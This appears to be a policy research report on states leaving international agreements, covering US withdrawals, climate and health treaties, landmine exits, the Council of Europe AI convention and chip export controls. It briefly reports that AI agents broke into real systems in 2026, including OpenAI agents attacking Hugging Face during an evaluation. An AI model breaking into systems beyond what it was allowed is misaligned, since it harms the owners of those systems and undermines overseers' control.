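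The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the few on the memorandum's list include the International Tropical Timber Organization, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the Colombo Plan Council, which supports development in Asia. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. Four of the UN entries are regional commissions of a single council. Another two, the UN University and the board on which the heads of UN agencies meet, have no member states, so the United States had no membership to give up. The UN University published this analysis and had a stake in the matter, but anyone can check the entries against the memorandum.

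Trump kept the United States in the organisations where it has the most power. It remains in the UN, where it can veto Security Council resolutions, and in the World Bank, where it holds the largest share of the votes. WBHM's *U.S. to exit 66 international organizations in further retreat from global cooperation* reports that American officials also want more influence in standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, such as the International Telecommunication Union.

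The administration gave sovereignty and cost as its main reasons. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) accused many of the bodies of promoting "radical climate policies", global governance and ideological programmes, and complained that taxpayers had spent billions with little return. Rubio said that the organisations "actively seek to constrain American sovereignty", according to The Jerusalem Post.

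The savings are small. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calculated that American spending on the listed bodies came to less than 3 per cent of what the country gave international organisations in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026). The State Department meanwhile promised $2 billion for UN humanitarian work in 2026. Devex's *Making sense of the US withdrawal from 66 international organizations* suggests the announcement was perhaps as much about optics as about breaking with the international system.

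Concerns about sovereignty only partly explain which bodies the United States chose to leave. Some, such as a study group on lead and zinc and a forum of European highway laboratories, cannot outvote it on anything important to it. A government worried about losing control would be more likely to leave the more powerful organisations, but the United States has enough votes in those to protect itself. The list is better explained by its disagreement with most other members on particular subjects. Roughly a quarter of the entries deal with climate, energy or nature, and others deal with development, women's rights or migration. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call this an à la carte approach to UN membership and describe the United States as a preference outlier.

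The administration did not cite any growing cross-border danger as a reason to leave. The review began in February 2025, more than a year before AI agents broke into real systems in summer 2026, so the list cannot have been a response to those incidents.

### Digital bodies on the list

No body devoted to AI appears among the 66, but three deal with security or rights online. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* describes them:

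- The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of 42 governments that opposes censorship and internet shutdowns. The United States helped to found it and chaired it in 2023, when its priorities included safeguards for AI based on human rights.
- The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries to build up their cyber defences. It has more than 260 members and partners, including over 60 countries.
- The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats trains governments to deal with disinformation, election interference and attacks that combine physical and digital means.

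These three exits fit poorly with the administration's reasoning, since it says that cybersecurity remains a priority. It did not explain any of them separately. A former president of the Global Forum, who wrote the article, says he can only guess at the motives. He thinks the administration left the coalition because it has turned away from human rights bodies and wants AI development largely free of human rights safeguards, and left the European centre because it distrusts work on disinformation. He found the exit from his own forum hardest to understand, because the forum places no limits on American conduct. He suggests that the United States may now help other countries directly, choosing its partners one by one.

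That would fit the nationalist retrenchment hypothesis at least partly, since cyber threats were growing and a government replaced a shared programme with its own. But the hypothesis says that the growing threat causes the exit, and the author attributes the exit to domestic quarrels over disinformation and human rights. The Record's *US announces withdrawal from dozens of international treaties* points out that the list also omits the bodies with most influence over how states behave in cyberspace.

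### What has taken effect

Trump's signature did not by itself end any treaty membership. On 8 January 2026 the IAI (2026), an institute for research on environmental change in the Americas, reminded its correspondents that a party must give six months' written notice through diplomatic channels to leave the institute's founding agreement. The administration has since acted on the list unevenly. It left the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, in January. The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) received a formal letter of withdrawal on 10 February and said it remained open to working with the United States again.

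Other notices took longer. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* dates the American notice to 23 July 2026 and the end of US membership to 21 October. Canada left the same agreement in 2013 and rejoined in November 2023. The change log in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)*, another treaty on the list, showed no American notice up to 17 July, though it showed that Madagascar and Syria had ratified the statute since the memorandum.

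The process has also gone beyond the original list. On 28 September 2026 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Group of States against Corruption, which checks whether governments meet the Council of Europe's anti-corruption standards. Only Russia and Belarus had left before. According to ETV Bharat's *US Withdraws From European Anti-Corruption Panel* (2026), the State Department said it preferred tools such as visa restrictions, sanctions and targeted foreign aid. This is the clearest American example of leaving a shared arrangement to handle the same problem alone. However, the department complained about the cost and the lack of benefit to national security, and did not claim that corruption had grown worse.

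Few states have copied the list. Israel came closest when, days after the memorandum, its foreign ministry said it would cut ties with several UN bodies, including UN Women and the UN's trade and development body, both on the American list. Israel had long complained that UN bodies treat it unfairly, so the American decision probably affected the timing more than the motive.

### Climate

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Under this 2015 treaty, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and reports on its progress. Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, saying the agreement put unfair burdens on American workers and industry. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, and President Joe Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021, according to a chronology in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. Trump ordered the second exit on 20 January 2025, the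 day he returned to office. The official notice, the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025), dates the withdrawal to 27 January 2025 and its legal effect to a year later.

The United States was still a party to the Paris Agreement when it stayed away from the COP30 climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, as The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) reports.

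The January 2026 memorandum extended the withdrawals to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, and Trump did not leave it during his first term. The United Nations (2026) received notice on 27 February 2026, and the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so after that date a future president will have to rejoin the convention first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) explains this obstacle and reports that 18 members of the House of Representatives went to the November 2026 summit in Türkiye. One of them, Yassamin Ansari, said Democratic gains in the midterm elections offered a chance to start working towards a return, but she did not expect the United States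 to resume a leading role before a Democratic president took office in 2029.

The danger grew over this period. When Trump signed the memorandum, scientists expected 2025 to be the second- or third-warmest year on record, Pulver notes. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' policies, estimated that current policies would warm the world by 2.6°C by the end of the century, and that the US exit from the Paris Agreement would add 0.1°C. The United Nations has since projected another 2.2 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1.2°C) of warming this century, according to KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*.

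Rising danger does not explain when the United States left and rejoined the Paris Agreement. Warming continued throughout, including when the country rejoined in 2021, and each change of course followed a change of president. Trump's administration plays down the danger, so he did not leave because he thought it had become too great for cooperation to handle.

Worsening warming could cause withdrawals indirectly, if governments adopt more expensive policies and voters who resent the expense elect leaders who promise to leave. Trump's 2017 complaint about jobs fits that account. But the Paris Agreement lets each government choose its own target and has no financial penalty for missing it, so a president who objected only to the expense could have set a weaker target and stayed. Other governments that faced the same warming and the same resentment over energy prices did not leave.

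No other state has followed the United States. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* describes it as the first and only country to announce that it wants to leave the convention. Iran, Libya and Yemen are also outside the Paris Agreement, but they never ratified it. Argentina was the most likely to follow, because President Javier Milei is an ally of Trump and had called his negotiators home from the November 2024 summit. It was still a party to the Paris Agreement when the American exit took effect in January 2026.

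If the domino argument were right, the US exit should have prompted others, because the United States is the second-largest emitter and had been an important source of climate finance. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, responded in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that all other nations were "stepping forward together". Warming projections show that this was too optimistic. Governments can remain parties while doing far too little, so the membership count is a poor guide to their effort. But after nearly two years, other states had not followed the United States out.

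### Health

The timing of the American exit from the WHO fits the hypothesis better, at least at first, because it came within months of a sudden rise in a cross-border danger. The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. In May, Trump wrote to its director-general giving him 30 days to commit to major improvements. Later that month he announced that the United States would leave, citing the organisation's handling of the pandemic. The government gave formal notice in July.

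Trump's letter to the WHO was also an ultimatum, and the sequence of demand, threat and notice of withdrawal is close to what von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect of a government that is bargaining. The pandemic set off the dispute, but Trump's complaints were that the WHO had deferred too much to China and had responded badly. Biden revoked the notice on his first day in office in January 2021, before it took effect.

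Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO again in January 2025. He accused it of demanding unfair payments from the United States and failing to stay independent of its members' political influence, and he again criticised its record on COVID-19. Its constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, with American dues still unpaid. The emergency phase of the pandemic had been over for more than a year when Trump gave this second notice, which followed an election and repeated an old complaint.

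On 5 February 2025, sixteen days after Trump's order, Milei's government announced that Argentina would also leave the WHO, citing deep differences over the pandemic and the organization's lack of independence from the influence of some states. It confirmed the decision in May during a visit by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary. The short interval and the similarity to the wording of Trump's order make this a good candidate for contagion. Milei had also campaigned against lockdowns before Trump returned to office, so he shared the grievance and may have needed only an example. Argentina was the only one of more than 190 members to follow, and it stayed in the Paris Agreement, so it was not simply copying American exits.

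The remaining members meanwhile negotiated a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. Talks began after a special session of the WHO's governing assembly in December 2021 and missed their original deadline of May 2024. Trump's order of January 2025 ended American participation. Negotiators settled most of the text in April, and the assembly adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy and Poland.

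The WHO pandemic agreement aims to spread vaccines, tests and treatments more fairly in the next pandemic. Governments worried about losing control got a clause confirming that the WHO cannot order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates. The parties accepted a shared framework for a larger danger but kept control of the decisions voters had fought over. This is one way to raise the benefits of membership without adding much to its burden.

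The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2025, does not yet bind any country. When the assembly adopted the text, members still had to agree an annex on how countries will share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that result. They aimed to have the annex ready for the May 2026 assembly. Countries can sign the agreement only once the assembly has adopted the annex, and it takes effect after 60 of them have ratified it.

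Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American departure may have helped by letting the remaining members agree on things that had been impossible before. They put this as a question and answer it only with "possibly not". When the United States left, the talks had been under way for three years and much of the text already existed. The hardest dispute, over pathogens and vaccines, was between developing countries and European governments with large drug industries, and it continued after the American exit. A safer conclusion is that the departure of the largest funder did not stop the others from finishing the text. Their willingness to negotiate after COVID-19 supports Wilkinson and colleagues, who expect crises to produce cooperation, although even finishing the text took more than five years from the start of the pandemic.

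### Landmines and cluster munitions

Russia's neighbours are the strongest example of several states leaving an agreement because a danger had grown. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Russia, China and the United States have joined neither treaty, and Russia has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in February 2022.

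Lithuania moved first. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the cluster munitions convention, and it became the first country to do so. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, and Finland announced on 1 April that it would do the same. No state had ever left that treaty. All five completed the process within a year:

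| State | Treaty | Formal notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Ottawa | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Ottawa | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Ottawa | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Both conventions require a departing state to explain its reasons, so the motives are better documented than for most exits. The four defence ministers said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons to defend the alliance's eastern flank. They promised to keep observing humanitarian law, including the protection of civilians. Finland's government described Russia as a long-term danger to Europe. Unlike the United States, these governments gave a growing danger as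 their reason for leaving.

The withdrawals came later than a simple version of the hypothesis would predict. Lithuania gave its first withdrawal notice two and a half years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the Ottawa notices came after more than three. Governments needed time to see how the war was going, and minefields in Ukraine had proved very effective at slowing an advancing army. The joint recommendation came two weeks after Trump paused military aid to Ukraine. Doubts about American protection may have added to the fear of Russia, though the ministers did not cite them.

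The five states left around the same time. They faced the same neighbour, and four of them announced their decision together. Their exits are closer to the whaling case, in which states with a common complaint reached their limits, than to a chain of imitation, though each government presumably found it easier to leave in company. Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions convention did not spread because the other four had never joined it, so leaving brought Lithuania into line with them.

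The danger in this case came from a hostile state outside the treaty that freely used a weapon the treaty denied to its members, which is not the kind of danger the hypothesis describes. In terms of the previous section's invented example, the burden of membership, *c*, rose sharply for countries on Russia's border, while *r* was close to zero because their restraint did nothing to reduce the threat of invasion. By contrast, staying in the Paris Agreement or the WHO does not make a country less able to protect itself from heat or disease. An AI agreement would come under the same pressure as the Ottawa Convention if it barred its members from a military use that a rival outside it was developing.

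The five governments also kept cooperating with other states as they left. They coordinated their departure and justified it by the needs of NATO, which Finland had joined only in April 2023 in response to the same invasion. As the threat from Russia grew, these states took on a more demanding commitment to their allies while leaving a treaty that limited how they could fight.

More than 160 states had joined the Ottawa Convention, and no government outside the region around Russia gave notice of withdrawal in 2025. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined that year. Ukraine, which was at war, could not leave in the ordinary way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is engaged in an armed conflict. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead, and several other parties objected that the treaty does not allow this.

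Norway, which also borders Russia in the Arctic, stayed in the landmine convention. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that it was important to preserve the stigma attached to mines. Norway's border with Russia is shorter than Finland's, and Norway had helped to create the convention, which governments adopted in Oslo. The growing threat pushed the states that felt most exposed towards leaving, but Norway was more attached to the treaty and accepted the risk.

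## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention, the main treaty on AI, does not yet bind any state, so no state can leave it the way Finland and Poland left a landmine treaty that had bound them for years.

The treaty's full title begins "Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence" and goes on to name human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, which drew it up, is a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. According to the Council of Europe, one committee began studying whether such a treaty was feasible in 2019, and a second began drafting it in 2022. The United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See took part as observers, alongside the EU and six other non-members: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September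 2024.

Sources differ on whether the convention is binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI, while *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes it as non-binding as of March 2026. Governments wrote it to create legal obligations, but these take effect only once enough signatories have ratified it.

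### What parties would have to do

In the treaty text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published, most of the articles on principles, remedies and risk management require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some end. A government can therefore count laws it already has. The main duties are:

- Principles (Articles 6 to 13): parties must protect dignity, equality and privacy in the use of AI, and ensure transparency, including ways to identify AI-generated content. Each party does this in a manner that suits its own legal system.
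- Remedies (Articles 14 and 15): people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed, and to complain to an authority.
- Risk management (Article 16): parties must identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, they must require testing before first use. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium.
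- Oversight (Articles 24 and 26): each party must set up or designate an independent national body to check compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining.

A Conference of the Parties could recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes. The convention has no court or penalties, and amendments take effect only after every party accepts them. In Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's terms, members would pool and delegate very little authority. Parties from outside the Council of Europe would have to help pay for the conference. Their share would be small, but the United States has complained about the cost of other bodies.

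### Companies, security and defence

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" that address the same risks. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

Three signatories had made this declaration by October 2026. Norway will apply the obligations directly to companies, and the EU will do so through its 2024 AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. A party can amend its declaration at any time, so a government that regrets strict rules for companies could switch to the looser option and remain a party. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* attributes the way the treaty covers public authorities and private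 actors to its negotiation within the Council of Europe.

A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. National defence is entirely outside the convention. Because the AI convention does not deny its members any weapon that a rival might use, the pressure that drove five states out of the Ottawa Convention could hardly arise here.

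Article 3 also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and it is unclear whether a break-in at a technology firm would count as interference with human rights. The exception fits that year's Medicare incident better, since health records raise privacy questions. But Australia, which helped to draft the convention, has not signed it.

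The convention also contains no rules aimed at the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* looked for duties directed at general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, and found none in the text, so the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no such duties by doing so. In the invented example, the convention would remove only a small share, *r*, of the damage from frontier models, and its burden, *c*, would also be small. A rise in the danger from those models gives a government little reason to leave the convention or to join it sooner.

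### Starting and leaving

Article 30 requires five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, to ratify, accept or approve the convention before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth signatory deposited its papers on 10 December 2026, for example, the waiting period would end on 10 March 2027 and the convention would take effect on 1 April.

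The exit clause, Article 35, uses the same formula. A party may withdraw from the convention at any time, without giving reasons, by notifying the Council of Europe's secretary general, and its obligations end between three and four months later. This notice period is shorter than the six or twelve months that Helfer found most common and the six months that the landmine treaty required. The convention is stricter about reservations, by which a state joins but opts out of particular terms. It allows only one, which lets a federal state limit its obligations to fit its constitutional division of powers.

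If easy exits encourage states to join, as Helfer argues, states should have quickly ratified a convention this easy to leave. They have not, though governments also had little to gain from joining early.

### Who has signed and ratified

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the convention's page in the Dutch Treaty Database, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026:

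| Date of signature | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
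| 27 January 2026 | Armenia |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania |

Only the EU has ratified the convention. It deposited its ratification papers on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of Council of Europe ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, also lists only the EU as having ratified by September.

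The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so those three will probably come from the 15 other member states that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

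### The American signature

The United States signed the convention under President Biden, four and a half months before Trump returned to office. Trump's administration has not ratified the convention or renounced the signature. In October 2026 Overheid.nl still listed the United States as a signatory, with no renunciation or American declaration. The memorandum of January 2026 listed the Venice Commission but not the convention, and the September notice concerned only the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group.

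The signature is best described as idle. Its legal effect is easiest to see by comparing what the administration could have done:

- Ratify: the United States would accept the convention's obligations, which would bind it once the convention was in force. If the president treated it as a treaty under the American constitution, two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent.
- Disown the signature: the United States would tell the Council of Europe that it did not intend to become a party. That would end its duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Trump's first administration did this in 2019 with the Arms Trade Treaty, which President Obama's government had signed.
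- Leave it idle: the United States remains a signatory with only the Article 18 duty. It has no reports to file and no measures to adopt, and a later president could ratify without signing again.

Even the Article 18 duty not to defeat a signed treaty's object and purpose is weak here. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The AI convention also leaves so much to national choice that repealing a domestic AI rule would probably not defeat its object and purpose.

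An unratified signature is weak evidence that a state is pulling back. The administration knew how to disown a signature and was willing to leave other Council of Europe bodies, but it did not disown this signature. It may have seen some value in keeping the option to ratify, or the convention may have required so little that nobody bothered to withdraw. The American position also looks the same from the outside as the British or Japanese one, since no state has ratified. The change of administration in January 2025 makes American ratification less likely, and it came more than a year before the 2026 risk markers.

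Other states signed the convention despite the American position. Canada and Japan did so at the AI summit in Paris, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. Eight more countries followed over the next 16 months, and the EU ratified during the same period. This evidence clearly points away from states following the US, but it is modest because signing requires little of a state.

### Whether the flow changed in 2026

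Seven states signed in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, so the pace hardly changed before the summer. North Macedonia signed in May and Albania in June, around the time that METR and the UK AI Security Institute published their measurements. No signature appears between Albania's and 23 October, a gap of 130 days. The longest previous gap was 110 days.

That difference is too small to show a slowdown, particularly since the database can lag. Overheid.nl recorded the signatures of Uruguay and of Bosnia and Herzegovina about a month late, so it might not yet show a signature from late September or October. There are also few eligible states left to sign. Until the convention is in force, only the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the non-members that helped to draft it can sign. Of the 19 members outside the EU, 15 have signed, leaving Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.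 Of the 11 non-member states that helped to draft it, five have signed. China, Russia and India would need an invitation, which the convention allows only after it enters into force.

Serbia comes closest to having moved to another grouping, but it had never signed the European convention and so had no commitment under it to abandon. On 16 July 2026 it was among 29 states that signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, as HuffPost Greece (2026) reported, citing Reuters. The signing was not a response to the Hugging Face attack, which became public the same day, because China had proposed the organisation a year earlier.

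Ratification did not speed up either. The EU ratified the convention before the summer's incidents and began preparing to do so well before the spring measurements. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) sets out the proposed decision to conclude the convention on the Union's behalf. The European Parliament then approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. Even with the AI Act already in place, the EU took 20 months from signature to ratification. A government alarmed by the Hugging Face attack in July could hardly have finished the same process by October.

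After 25 months, the AI convention is not unusually late. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, opened in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004. Its convention on joint productions of television series needs only three. Nine states signed it when it opened in March 2026, but it had not entered into force when Switzerland signed that November, as *Bundesamt für Kultur* reports.

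Governments also have routine work to do between signing and ratifying. When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister praised the flexibility the convention gives states, and the government planned a legal analysis and changes to national law before ratifying, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk.

Some of the delay could still reflect reluctance. According to Portfolio, Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that governments gain a reputation for supporting rights-based rules by signing, before any of the treaty's mechanisms start operating. He suggests that some may hesitate because the Conference of the Parties could gradually narrow their freedom to regulate, especially while competitors accept no similar duties. This is close to the mechanism behind the nationalist retrenchment hypothesis, but he does not show that it delayed any particular government.

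A government that dropped a ratification bill, disowned its signature or cited the danger from AI as a reason to stay out would be stronger evidence of retreat. The treaty records to October contain no disowned signature. States were also still willing to sign other Council of Europe treaties. UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026) reports that eight members and the EU signed a new protocol on confiscating criminal assets on 14 October 2026, the day it opened for signature. Four of the eight, including the United Kingdom, had already signed the AI convention.

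In November the European Parliament called for another international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to cover technologies that affect global security. The vote was 405 to 133, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution does not bind governments, and any such agreement would have to cover the security and defence uses that negotiators left out of the Council of Europe's convention.

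## Export controls and supply-chain agreements

Governments already use export control regimes to coordinate restrictions on technologies that affect global security. The most important regime for AI is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996. Its 42 members control exports of conventional weapons and dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military uses), such as advanced chips and the machines that make them.

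### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced a Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. A member of that committee could veto another member's sale. Wassenaar's founders dropped the veto and admitted Russia. Other members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye, Ukraine, every EU country except Cyprus and, since 2017, India. China and Israel are not members. The arrangement rests on political commitments rather than a treaty and has a small secretariat in Vienna.

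Members agree on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies. Their experts propose changes during the year, and a plenary meeting adopts them each December by consensus, so any member can block a change. Each government then writes the lists into its own law and decides whether to license a particular sale. Members also tell one another about arms deliveries and licences they have refused. If the Netherlands refuses to license the sale of a sensitive machine to a buyer outside the arrangement, Japan can later license essentially the same sale but has to report it to the other members.

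The founding text also states that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. Controls designed to hold back one country, such as the American chip controls on China, would therefore fit the arrangement poorly even if every member supported them.

In December 2021 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, could still agree by consensus to control design software for the next generation of transistors and two materials used in high-power chips. Two months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and many of the other members cut off its supply of advanced technology. Since then, members that want to deny Russia an item have needed its consent to add that item to the control list. The members have made mostly minor changes to the list at later plenary meetings.

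When the Wassenaar Arrangement was unable to adopt new controls, the other members introduced their own without leaving it. Spain in 2023, and France, the United Kingdom and Canada in 2024, put controls on quantum computers and other new technologies into national law. The United States did the same in September 2024 and waived its licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls. In September 2025 the European Commission added items to the EU's common control list that Wassenaar had been unable to adopt.

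There is no known case of a state leaving Wassenaar, and it was not among the 66 bodies in the American memorandum of January 2026. In terms of the earlier invented example, the share of damage that membership removes, *r*, has fallen close to zero for new technologies. But the burden, *c*, is also tiny, because each member decides its own licences and can control more than the lists require. The older entries still have value, so members have little reason to leave. Russia has stayed and blocked new controls, while the others have remained members and done new work elsewhere. Both responses were caused by the war in Ukraine and had little to do with AI.

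### Chip controls outside Wassenaar

The most important controls on AI cover the specialised chips that developers use to train and run large models, and the machines that make those chips. States adopted these controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

| Date | Step | Who acted | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China | United States, alone | Risk: military and surveillance use |
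| July 2023 | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment | Japan, after talks with the United States | Risk: military use |
| September 2023 | Licences for some advanced chipmaking machines | Netherlands, after the same talks | Mostly risk, partly advantage |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips | United States, alone | Both |
| March 2025 | Blacklisting of 80 foreign entities | United States, alone | Risk: military use |
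| May 2025 | Rescission of the Diffusion Rule | United States, alone | Advantage |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing of Nvidia's H200 chip for China | United States, alone | Mostly advantage |

These controls address a narrower kind of risk than the one in the nationalist retrenchment hypothesis. The American government feared what the Chinese armed forces and police could do with powerful computers. It did not present the rules as a response to AI systems that escape control or to accidents that spread across borders. Reducing this narrower risk is also hard to separate from seeking a technological advantage. In September 2022, weeks before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced chips.

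The United States could not make the policy work alone for long, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important chipmaking machines and could have sold China what American firms no longer could. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, and Japan and the Netherlands then passed their own rules, neither of which named China. The Dutch government told its parliament that it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid strategic dependence and preserve the country's technological leadership.

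Allies did not adopt export controls entirely by choice. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, writes that many did so voluntarily, including the United Kingdom and Canada, but that American officials "warned and even bullied others". In March 2024 three American departments reminded foreign companies that American law can cover goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. An ally that declined to pass its own rules might therefore still have had its companies bound by American ones.

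The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. It let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely, capped purchases by most other countries and continued to bar China, Russia and other embargoed states. It would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The administration wanted to keep advanced AI out of hostile hands and ensure that companies built the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries.

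The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies were due to comply with it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's complaint that the rule "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal step as a policy of not enforcing the rule. The rule affected the whole world, but abandoning it was not a withdrawal from a commitment, because no other government had agreed to it. Dozens of governments, including NATO members such as Poland, faced fewer limits once it was gone.

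The United States continued to impose controls on particular companies. Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China* reports that the March 2025 blacklist included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and subsidiaries of Inspur, a large server maker. The Commerce Department accused them of helping to develop advanced AI and supercomputers for customers close to the Chinese military. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing the idea of national security and promised to defend Chinese firms.

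The H200 decision, by contrast, loosened American export controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration had stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules, but it reversed this within months. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. He cited benefits to jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. The Commerce Department then stopped presuming that it would refuse such licences and began reviewing applications case by case, with conditions on volume, testing and security.

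The timing of US chip controls fits poorly with the idea that growing AI risk drives states to act alone. The United States imposed its first sweeping controls five months before the release of GPT-4 and loosened them in 2025 and 2026, while models were becoming much more capable. As of November 2026, the United States and its partners still described coordinated export controls as an aim, and companies in different countries were still subject to different national rules.

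### The suspension of Mythos and Fable in June 2026

The US Commerce Department can privately notify a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, using what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In June 2026 it used the same legal tool on AI models.

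Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it for cyber defence. About 50 had access, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

- 12 June: at 5:21 in the afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States and even as an Anthropic employee. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it cut off everyone.
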